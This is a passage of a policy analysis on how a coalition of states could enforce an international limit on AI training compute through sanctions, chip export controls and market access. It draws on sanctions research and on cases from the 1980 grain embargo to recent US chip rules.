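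Wider cooperation increased the economic pressure. When the leading state acted alone, it accounted for 18 per cent of the target's trade on average, and the sanctions cost the target about 1 per cent of its gross national product (GNP). When cooperation was significant, the sanctioning states accounted for 56 per cent of the target's trade and the cost rose to 3.6 per cent of GNP. But unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, more cooperation was associated with smaller concessions.

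Drezner's statistical model places each case on a scale according to how much the target conceded. Combining his estimates gives the following differences from a state acting alone, if the cost to the target stays the same:

| Level of cooperation | No institution | Institution in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

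An extra cost to the target of 1 per cent of GNP raises a case by only 0.21 on this scale, so the added economic pressure from a broad coalition is far too small to offset the drop of 1.78. But only ten of the 110 cases involved significant cooperation, and Drezner found institutional support in just 24 episodes, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Drezner concluded that targets hold out because they expect coalitions to fall apart. He also considered the alternative explanation that states seek more partners against the most stubborn targets, but he found no sign of this in the factors he could measure.

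The American grain embargo of 1980 fits his explanation. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales to it, and Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina promised not to replace the withheld grain. A few days later, Moscow offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina announced that it would not take part in the embargo and signed a five-year contract in April. Australia and then Canada also began selling more, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

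In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. According to Poliscidata's *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*, the advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution was involved.

The number of issues matters because coalition partners may want different things. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan, 2002) models this problem. Suppose one partner wants a forbidden training run stopped, while two others would settle for an inspection and a share in the finished system. The rival could satisfy those two and continue the run. A coalition is harder to divide if it makes a single demand, such as that the rival stay below 10^26 operations.

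Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, extended the data to 1,412 cases. Among the 1,024 with a known outcome, the target gave way at least partly in 51 per cent of multilateral cases (170 of 335) and 31 per cent of unilateral ones (214 of 689). This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

A much stricter test suggests that having more sanctioning states does little by itself. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors that researchers had linked to success and ran a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution consistently raised the chance of success, but having more than one sanctioning state had no consistent effect. The 20-point gap in the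 simple comparison may therefore reflect the institutions and heavier costs that often come with a coalition, although the two studies also covered different years and counted success differently.

The two datasets give different results for multilateral sanctions in general, but in both, coalitions backed by an institution do better. Five partners with a standing body that rules on breaches would probably pose a more convincing threat than eight that had only signed a statement. Researchers could check this against more recent cases in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, whose third release covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022 and separates multilateral sanctions from unilateral ones.

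### Threats and imposed sanctions

Sanctions imposed after a breach come too late to deter it, so the evidence on threats is the most relevant. Morgan and his colleagues counted 576 cases in which the target gave way or negotiated a settlement. In 262 of them (45 per cent), the target did so before anyone had imposed a sanction. Studies that cover only imposed sanctions leave out these cases, just as studies of crises leave out the rivals that an alliance had already deterred.

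Bapat and his colleagues analysed 664 threats separately from 510 cases of imposed sanctions. Institutions and severe costs mattered in both. Financial sanctions, which in their data are asset freezes and cuts in aid, tended to work less well than other measures when threatened but better when imposed, though neither result held in every version of the analysis. They suspect that targets which a threat could move had already given way before sanctions were imposed, leaving a different mix of cases. Governments may also find it hard to foresee how much a freeze will hurt until their banks try to make a payment.

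These data are also mainly about compellence. TIES records demands that a state change its policy, often one already in force, and almost half of the cases are trade disputes. Many standing laws threaten sanctions against any state that takes a certain action, such as testing a nuclear device. Morgan and his colleagues count such a law as a case only for states that violate it, because counting every state that complied would make threats look far too effective. Under the same coding, a law penalising breaches of a compute rule would enter the data only after a state had broken the rule, so the 45 per cent figure cannot show how often a standing threat prevents a breach.

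### States that fill the gap

Targets of sanctions often replace lost business by turning to countries outside the coalition. Researchers call governments that help a target for political reasons "black knights", to distinguish them from countries whose firms trade with it for profit. Bryan Early studied 96 American sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2006. According to Poliscidata's summary, black knights alone did not make the sanctions more likely to fail, but political and commercial help together made success much less likely.

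Foreign aid to the target also affects whether sanctions succeed. In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early reported that when a target's aid rose modestly, sanctions were about 9 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year and 41 per cent more likely to end in failure. When its aid fell modestly, they were 9 per cent more likely to succeed and 30 per cent less likely to fail.

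The states that profit from American sanctions are often American allies. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of course notes, quotes Early's argument that allies cooperate when it costs them little and use the alliance as cover when they can make money. He names Britain, Canada and Japan among those most likely to do so. This is a problem for a compute coalition, because its most valuable members would also have the most sales to lose.

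The effect of these outsiders can be put into a simple formula:

loss = trade at stake × partners' share of that trade × share that the target cannot divert

Suppose the sixth state would lose trade worth 10 if every country stopped dealing with it. Partners that hold 60 per cent of this trade join the sanctions, which puts 6 at risk. The target diverts half of that to other countries, so it loses 3. Other combinations give these losses:

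| Partners' share of trade | 20% diverted | 50% diverted | 80% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The partners could raise the target's loss from 3 to 4.5 by expanding their coalition to cover 90 per cent of the trade. They could instead raise it to 4.8 by reducing diversion to 20 per cent, which is the purpose of secondary sanctions. Expanding the coalition also affects diversion, because each new partner leaves the target with fewer countries to trade with. The remaining outsiders then become more valuable to the target, which will pay them more, as Moscow paid Argentina.

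The formula measures trade rather than income. A country that loses exports worth 3 can put the workers and materials to other uses, so its income usually falls by less than 3. The loss can be greater if the country can no longer buy a part that its factories need and nobody else makes.

### The warnings to Russia in 2021 and 2022

From late 2021, Russia massed well over 100,000 troops near Ukraine. The United States and its partners relied heavily on the threat of sanctions to prevent an invasion, because Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight there. On 12 December, the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, warned of "massive consequences and severe cost" if Russia attacked. EU leaders used almost the same words four days later.

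The partners did specify some penalties. On 25 January 2022, American officials told reporters that they would begin with the most severe measures. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, they had increased pressure gradually. The officials described export controls on technology for fields such as AI, quantum computing and aerospace. On 7 February, Biden said an invasion would mean the end of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, stood beside him and promised unity but did not name the pipeline.

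The allies left much else vague. They did not publish a list of the banks they would cut off, commit to removing Russia from SWIFT, or publicly threaten to freeze its central bank's reserves. Nor did they say they would stop buying Russian oil and gas, on which much of Europe depended. It was also briefly unclear what would trigger the penalties. On 19 January, Biden suggested that a "minor incursion" might leave the allies arguing about how to respond. The next day, he said that any Russian units crossing the border would count as an invasion.

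Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days, the United States and its partners removed several Russian banks from SWIFT and blocked Russia's central bank from using about $300 billion, roughly half of its reserves. Most of the money was in Europe, much of it at Euroclear, a Belgian firm that holds securities for banks, so the United States could not have frozen it alone.

One explanation for the failure to deter Russia is that Moscow underestimated the penalty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined they would freeze the reserves. If the partners had planned the freeze months earlier and warned Russia publicly, they might have deterred it, but they would also have given it time to move its money. Moving two-thirds of the $300 billion would have left only $100 billion to freeze.

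Another explanation is that President Vladimir Putin doubted the partners' unity. Their sanctions over Crimea had been limited, and Russia supplied about 40 per cent of the EU's imported gas. He also seems to have expected to take Kyiv within days, before the partners could agree on much. Yugoslavia's leaders made a similar mistake in 1999. A senior Yugoslav official quoted by Drezner said that Belgrade had expected NATO to split within weeks of starting to bomb the country.

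Putin may also have believed the threats and decided that Ukraine was worth the sanctions. In July 2021, he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia kept fighting after the sanctions turned out harsher than it had expected, which supports this explanation. But that is imperfect evidence about the decision to invade, because by then withdrawal would have meant admitting defeat.

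Finally, Putin may have expected sanctions whatever he did. He said on 18 February that the West would always find a pretext for them. If he meant it, the threat would have done much less to deter him. But he could have said it to make the threats look pointless.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the public record does not show how much each mattered. The expectation of a quick victory seems especially important, because it would have made the gains look secure and the penalty look small. The case is therefore stronger evidence that vague financial threats fail to deter a rapid seizure than that detailed threats fail when the rival believes them.

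The partners' objectives for the sanctions were also unclear both before and after the invasion, apparently because governments were pursuing several at once (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024). American officials had described deterrence as the purpose, but Biden told reporters on 24 March that "sanctions never deter". Sabatini and Isard (2025) report a wider concern that competing goals and exaggerated language create unrealistic expectations.

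Russia's economy did better under sanctions than forecast, which may have weakened future threats. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that it would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by 1 or 2 per cent, then grew the next year as military spending rose. Another rival could conclude that it would survive sanctions too, although Russia had oil and gas that other countries were keen to buy.

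### What similar sanctions on China would cost

China's economy was about ten times the size of Russia's in 2021, and its trade with the G7 was far larger. In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (2023), a report by the Atlantic Council and the research firm Rhodium Group, Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz estimated that G7 sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at immediate risk, not counting China's foreign reserves. That is about the annual output of the United Kingdom. The figure counts transactions that might stop, so each side would lose less income than that.

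Estimates of lost income come from related scenarios. *What if?* (2024), by Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues at Germany's Kiel Institute, estimated that a sudden end to trade with China would cost Germany about 5 per cent of its output at first and about 1.5 per cent in the long run. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade of Taiwan would reduce output in the first year by 8.9 per cent in China and 3.3 per cent in the United States. The blockade figures include the loss of Taiwanese chips, so they probably overstate the effect of sanctions alone.

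These estimates suggest that China would lose more than the United States, but that the partners' own losses would be large enough to make Beijing doubt the threat. China could also retaliate. Researchers disagree about whether threatening such expensive penalties helps. Martin's work implies that a leading state that accepts high costs is more convincing to its partners. But Drezner found that targets conceded less when sanctions cost the leading state more, and Bapat and his colleagues found no consistent effect.

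The partners could threaten to sanction only the AI developer, its data-centre operator and the banks that lend to them. This threat would be more believable than one of broader sanctions and would cost the partners less to carry out. A developer with foreign investors and customers might lose more from the sanctions than it would gain from a forbidden run. However, a government that wanted the run could compensate the developer or take over the project.

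### When an AI lead is worth more than lost growth

Suppose the sixth state expects its economy to grow by 4 per cent a year, and sanctions would cut growth to 2 per cent for five years. Its economy would then be about 9 per cent smaller than it would have been without sanctions. If its leaders believed that the new AI system would then raise growth to 6 per cent, they would expect to close that gap in about five more years. They might accept a smaller economy for ten years in return for a lasting advantage, particularly if they did not have to win an election during that time.

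A government that expects military superiority from the system may give little weight to lost growth, so the partners would gain little by expanding their coalition to cover 90 per cent of that government's trade instead of 60. Financial threats are better suited to breaches with modest commercial value, and to early steps such as refusing an inspection, when the rival does not yet have a system to offset its losses. Sanctions may take years to do their full damage, far longer than the run.

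## Export controls and market access

Sanctions may not stop a government that values an AI system more than economic growth, but a lack of chips can. Partners can try to deny it chips through export controls, which are laws that require firms to get a licence before they sell certain goods, software or knowledge abroad.

Partners can also ban the rival's goods or AI services from their markets. This only punishes the rival, but the threat is often easier to believe than a threat to restrict exports. Local AI firms gain customers when their government shuts out a foreign competitor, whereas a chip maker loses a sale when its government refuses an export licence.

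### Who controls the chip supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at firms such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, use specialised software to arrange billions of transistors. Most of this software comes from two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens of Germany.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon by lithography, which uses light to draw patterns on a sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print nearly as finely if the factory exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in fabrication, which takes months and also relies on tools from the United States and Japan.

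The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all HBM. Finally, an operator installs the chips in a data centre, where customers in other countries can rent them.

| Step | Main suppliers | States that could refuse supply | How soon a refusal could slow a run |
|---|---|---|---|
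| Design | Nvidia, AMD; Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for software | United States, partly Germany | Years |
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older machines | Netherlands and Japan; Germany and the United States through parts | Years |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | Months, once stocks run out |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Months, once stocks run out |
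| Cloud access | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, local operators | United States and the host country | The same day |

Lithography equipment has the fewest suppliers, but withholding it is among the slowest controls to take effect. Only losing cloud access could interrupt the imagined 87-day run once it had started. The other refusals would limit how many such runs the sixth state could attempt in later years.

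Partners would also have some power over the United States, because it depends on Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but not enough to replace its output in Taiwan. If partners used this power, however, Washington could withhold the design software and tools that those suppliers need. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection.

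### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can require a licence for goods that no American firm made, sometimes because of their American content. A foreign product usually needs a licence if controlled American parts exceed 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some chipmaking tools, any American content is enough.

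The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control most advanced chips this way. BIS applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

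In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more versions of the foreign direct product rule and placed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that BIS set the performance threshold low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. In May 2025 BIS warned that even using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

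BIS does punish foreign firms. Bosch, a German company, agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for supplying Huawei with $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). In February, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, for shipping $126 million of equipment to a restricted Chinese buyer through South Korea.

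If a firm makes a 20 per cent profit on forbidden sales and keeps it, a fine of half the value of the sales deters only if the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent, while a fine of twice their value deters at anything above 10 per cent. Whatever its size, the fine falls on the seller and may come late. Cadence paid a fine in 2025 for selling design tools between 2015 and 2020 to Chinese organisations that develop military supercomputers, but this did not recover the tools.

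BIS extended its export controls to rented computing in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese-owned companies. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the data centre starts serving such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

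The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer could not avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of many places, because the rule combines the performance of data centres that are linked to work as one, and a single training run would normally need those links.

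Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A customer that began the hypothetical 87-day run just before the rule took effect could have finished it before the deadline. To stop such a run, a coalition would have to close the customer's account before considering licences.

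### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the longest attempt by a coalition to deny technology to a rival. The United States and its West European allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Its controls later covered China, and its membership grew to 17, including Japan. CoCom had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of controlled goods, which each government enforced under its own law. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item as an exception.

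The Soviet Union had never accepted these limits, so CoCom was a test of whether sellers would keep a shared rule. The best-known breach began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for shaping ship propellers. It told Japanese officials they were a simpler model that CoCom allowed. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls.

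CoCom seems not to have known about the sale until December 1985, when a former employee of the trading company that had arranged it wrote to the committee. Japanese officials at first found no violation, and the government acted only in 1987, under American pressure and with new evidence from Norway. It barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and lengthened prison terms for export offences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred the US government from buying from Toshiba itself.

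The four machines sold for about $17 million, while Toshiba's sales in the United States exceeded $2 billion a year. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing one year of those sales would have outweighed the whole contract. The companies evidently thought they were unlikely to be caught or did not expect such a large penalty. Afterwards, every large exporter in the coalition knew that an illegal sale to Moscow could threaten its business in America.

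The Soviet Union still kept the machines, and American officials claimed that the equipment had made Soviet submarines quieter. This is disputed because the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The case is better evidence that a country with a large market can discipline a partner's firms than that it can reverse their sales.

CoCom closed in 1994. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also agree on lists of controlled goods, but each member decides which sales to allow. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, so states that want to restrict chipmaking tools have had to coordinate outside the arrangement.

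### Washington, Tokyo and The Hague

The Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld a licence for EUV exports to China since 2019. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of American equipment for making them. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* quotes the aims of the restrictions, which included limiting China's ability to "manufacture advanced semiconductors". American toolmakers stood to lose sales that Japanese and Dutch competitors could pick up.

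The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in September. Neither country named China in its rule. The controls match closely enough to have similar effects, but each government can change its own without breaking a promise.

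Chinese buyers had more than seven months to prepare. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. ASML said that many of these deliveries filled older orders, so stockpiling does not explain the whole increase. Still, the delay shows that buyers could stockpile if five partners announced a chip embargo before any of them had the law ready.

Washington used pressure and exemptions to keep its partners aligned. In October 2023 it claimed control over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts, and a year later the Dutch government took over licensing those models. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands.

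The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by barring ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The servicing ban would matter most in a crisis because it would reduce chip output much sooner than a sales ban. Machines already in a factory need spare parts and visits from engineers, whereas refusing new machines takes years to affect output.

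IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government objects to the bill's cost to ASML and insists that export controls are its own decision. The government prefers voluntary alignment. In the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, the allies likewise shared Washington's concern but refused to let it decide what their firms could sell.

### Looser chip sales, then tighter ones

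While Washington was asking its partners for stricter controls, it relaxed some of its own. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January BIS began reviewing applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions included that shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

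BIS approved licences for nearly 879,000 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so these chips would be enough for almost nine clusters like the one in the imagined run. Far fewer seem to have reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the head of BIS told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

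The November rule on data centres tightened the controls again and also required licences for more of the chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Samsung and TSMC suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia. On the day BIS announced the rule, Trump said that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

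These changes make it harder for a rival to know what would trigger or end penalties. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that Washington has increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool, beyond their main purpose of national security. If Beijing expects Washington to relax chip controls in exchange for trade concessions, it has less reason to think that following a compute rule would protect its chip supply. Partners also have reason to hesitate, because they could give up sales to China and then see an American firm receive a licence.

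### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Nine more parties joined in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, though other counts give 24. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

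The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators have called the group a club whose members could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain, though the State Department has always described it as an AI initiative. The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not require members to enforce anything. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend". On controls, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government keeps its existing policy. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

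Ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. It defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" they want to protect, and calls protecting them "a shared endeavor". They also resolved to set up working groups, and five have been proposed so far, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration contains no penalties and no limits on compute. Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed it.

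In Benson's data on alliances, treaties that let each ally decide what to do had no clear effect on disputes, and Pax Silica commits its members to less than most of those treaties did. Working groups could still prepare matching export orders, which would be more useful to a coalition than another declaration.

Membership does not protect a state from American controls either. One day after Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed in San Francisco, BIS announced its new rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and, apart from approved buyers, to the Emirates. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Israeli designers of advanced chips also cannot qualify for the easier of two routes to approval. Signatories get help buying American AI products, but their own firms appear ineligible to join the consortia in Washington's AI export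 programme, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

### What the controls have slowed

China has some of the world's best chip designers but cannot make enough advanced chips. SMIC, its largest contract chip maker, has no EUV machines, so it has used DUV machines to produce processors for Huawei, at higher cost and with more waste. American officials estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number BIS later licensed for sale to China in six months. The estimate is now old, and BIS has an interest in showing that its controls work, but Chinese companies still want foreign chips, which also suggests a shortage. Tencent's president said in November 2026 that the latest rule could slow the development of new models in the short term.

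Chinese firms have worked around export controls by renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones, designing their own and learning to train models with less computing. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia chips designed to comply with earlier American limits. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, around a thirtieth of the limit in the imagined agreement. The shortage of chips probably encouraged more efficient training methods, but competitors with more chips can copy them and benefit too.

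Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since at least 2014, well before the main export controls, so researchers can't attribute all of this progress to the controls.

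### Does using a choke point destroy it?

Critics argue that export controls lead the rival to replace whatever the partners withhold, which erodes the leverage the controls depend on. Before 2019, Chinese chip makers had little reason to buy inferior local tools. Once those chip makers risked losing access to foreign tools, local toolmakers gained guaranteed customers and experience.

Defenders of an embargo reply that the partners may need only a delay. Suppose the sixth state would take 15 years to build its own supply of advanced chips if it could keep importing them, and eight years under an embargo. The embargo would keep chips scarce there for eight years, but the partners would lose their influence seven years sooner. That is worthwhile if the most dangerous systems are likely to appear within five years, but not if they are more likely to appear in ten, when the state would already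 have its own supply.

The historical record does not show which figures are realistic. The Soviet Union spent decades copying Western computers and stayed well behind, but central planning was also to blame. China has far more engineers, customers and capital than the Soviet Union had, and it can hire people who have worked for foreign suppliers, but an EUV machine may be harder to copy than anything CoCom controlled.

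Delay is also worth less under a compute rule than in an open race. If the leaders' computing power quadruples every year, a rival two years behind has a sixteenth as much. But if everyone else has stopped at 10^26 operations, a rival delayed by two years still passes them, two years later than it otherwise would have. The partners gain only if they use the time, for example to improve inspections or to learn how to build safer systems.

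Partners also cannot deter a state by threatening to stop sales they have already stopped. The Trump administration has argued that selling the H200 strengthens the American technology ecosystem, and continued sales would leave Washington with something to withhold. However, chips last for years, and a rival that has bought 100,000 of them can finish its training run after sales end. Partners that wanted to keep their influence would do better to rent chips to the sixth state than to sell them, and to keep the chips in data centres on their own territory, where they could cut off access. The sixth state would see this danger and might insist on owning its chips, for instance by restricting rare earth exports until the partners agreed.

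### Why states joined the Montreal Protocol

Trade limits can also persuade states to accept a rule in the first place. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It required parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties in 1993. Most parties also stopped importing non-parties' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A state that had not joined could still trade if it proved it was meeting the protocol's limits.

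Such limits can become stronger as more states join. Suppose a country sells 10 units of affected goods abroad, and complying with the treaty would cost it 3. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, so joining is cheaper once members buy more than 30 per cent of those goods. When it joins, its market also closes to the remaining outsiders, so a country with the same sales but compliance costs of 8 may join later, once members buy more than 80 per cent of its goods.

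South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and accounts of the protocol often cite the trade limits as the reason. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The protocol now has 198 parties, so no states are left to exclude. The effect of the trade limits is hard to separate from the effects of the fund and of the affordable substitutes that chemical companies developed within a few years.

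The parties to the Montreal Protocol relied less on exclusion when a powerful member fell short. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties placed conditions on its exports and tied financial help to its progress. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with foreign funding.

A similar club for AI could admit products only from states that kept the compute rule. Members' AI firms would face fewer competitors, so unlike chip makers under an embargo, they would have a reason to lobby for enforcement. But violations would be harder to detect, because customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator but nobody can tell from using an AI service how much computing went into its training. The threat of exclusion would also do little to deter a state that wants a system mainly for its armed forces, because it would have no exports of that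 system to lose.

### The European Commission's power over AI models

The European Union already has a version of this power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce risks. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal or recall. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

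If a developer has an annual turnover of €50 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion, while withdrawing all its models from Europe would cost it €10 billion in sales each year. The Commission also does not need the unanimity that EU sanctions require. However, European customers would lose the models, and the developer's home government might retaliate.

These powers bind firms, wherever they are based, not states. An American or Chinese developer that meets the Act's requirements can sell in Europe even if its government has rejected every international limit on compute. To copy the Montreal Protocol, European legislators would have to make market access depend on the conduct of the developer's home state as well. Even then, if a government trained a forbidden system for its army without offering it for sale, the Commission would have no product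 to withdraw.

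## How a rival splits a coalition and what holds it together

A rival that faces a joint penalty from five states can try to pressure one of them into leaving. If the penalty works only when all five take part, losing one defeats it. Even if nobody leaves, the pressure may frighten the others into doing less. Governments have often used trade to pressure individual states, and the responses of those states' allies are the closest evidence of how a coalition enforcing a compute rule would hold up.

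### Pressing one partner at a time

The rival starts with the partner that depends on it most and is least able to retaliate. In the imagined agreement this is the smallest of the five, which buys its minerals from the sixth state. The sixth state stops those sales but keeps trading with the other four, so their companies have something to lose by getting involved. It then offers to resume sales, perhaps on better terms, if the smallest partner leaves the coalition. It makes this offer openly enough for the other four to notice.

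Suppose the compute rule is worth 3 to each of the five partners, or 15 in all, and collapses if any of them leaves. If the smallest partner stays, it loses minerals worth 5 and ends up 2 worse off (3 − 5). If it leaves, it breaks even, so it leaves. The rule then collapses, and the group loses 15 because staying would have meant a loss of 5 for one member.

If the other four each pay the smallest partner 1, it gains 2 by staying (3 − 5 + 4), and each of them still gains 2 (3 − 1). Any reward the rival offers for leaving raises the payment needed to keep the partner. If the rival offers new orders worth 3, the four must pay more than 5 in total. They could pay up to 12 before they would be better off without the rule, so the rival would need to offer more than 10 to outbid them.

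Compensation becomes harder to sustain if the pressure lasts. An embargo that costs the smallest partner 5 a year might cost the rival only 1 in lost sales, and the rival could wait for the four to stop paying. The four would also need to find another supplier or make the embargo more expensive for the rival.

The other partners learn from how the first one is treated. Suppose the rule can survive one departure, and each remaining partner sees a 50 per cent chance that it will be next, again with a loss of 5. Staying is still worth 0.5 on average (3 − 2.5). If the others leave the smallest partner to cope alone and that estimate rises to 70 per cent, the average value of staying falls to −0.5 (3 − 3.5).

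A rival can also split a coalition with rewards. In October 2026 China agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to the EU and to make progress on licences for rare earths. Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026) interprets these narrow concessions as partly an attempt to divide Brussels and Paris from the EU states most reluctant to restrict trade. But shortly before the talks, France and Germany had jointly signalled that they were ready for a trade conflict, so Beijing may also have conceded because the EU looked unusually united.

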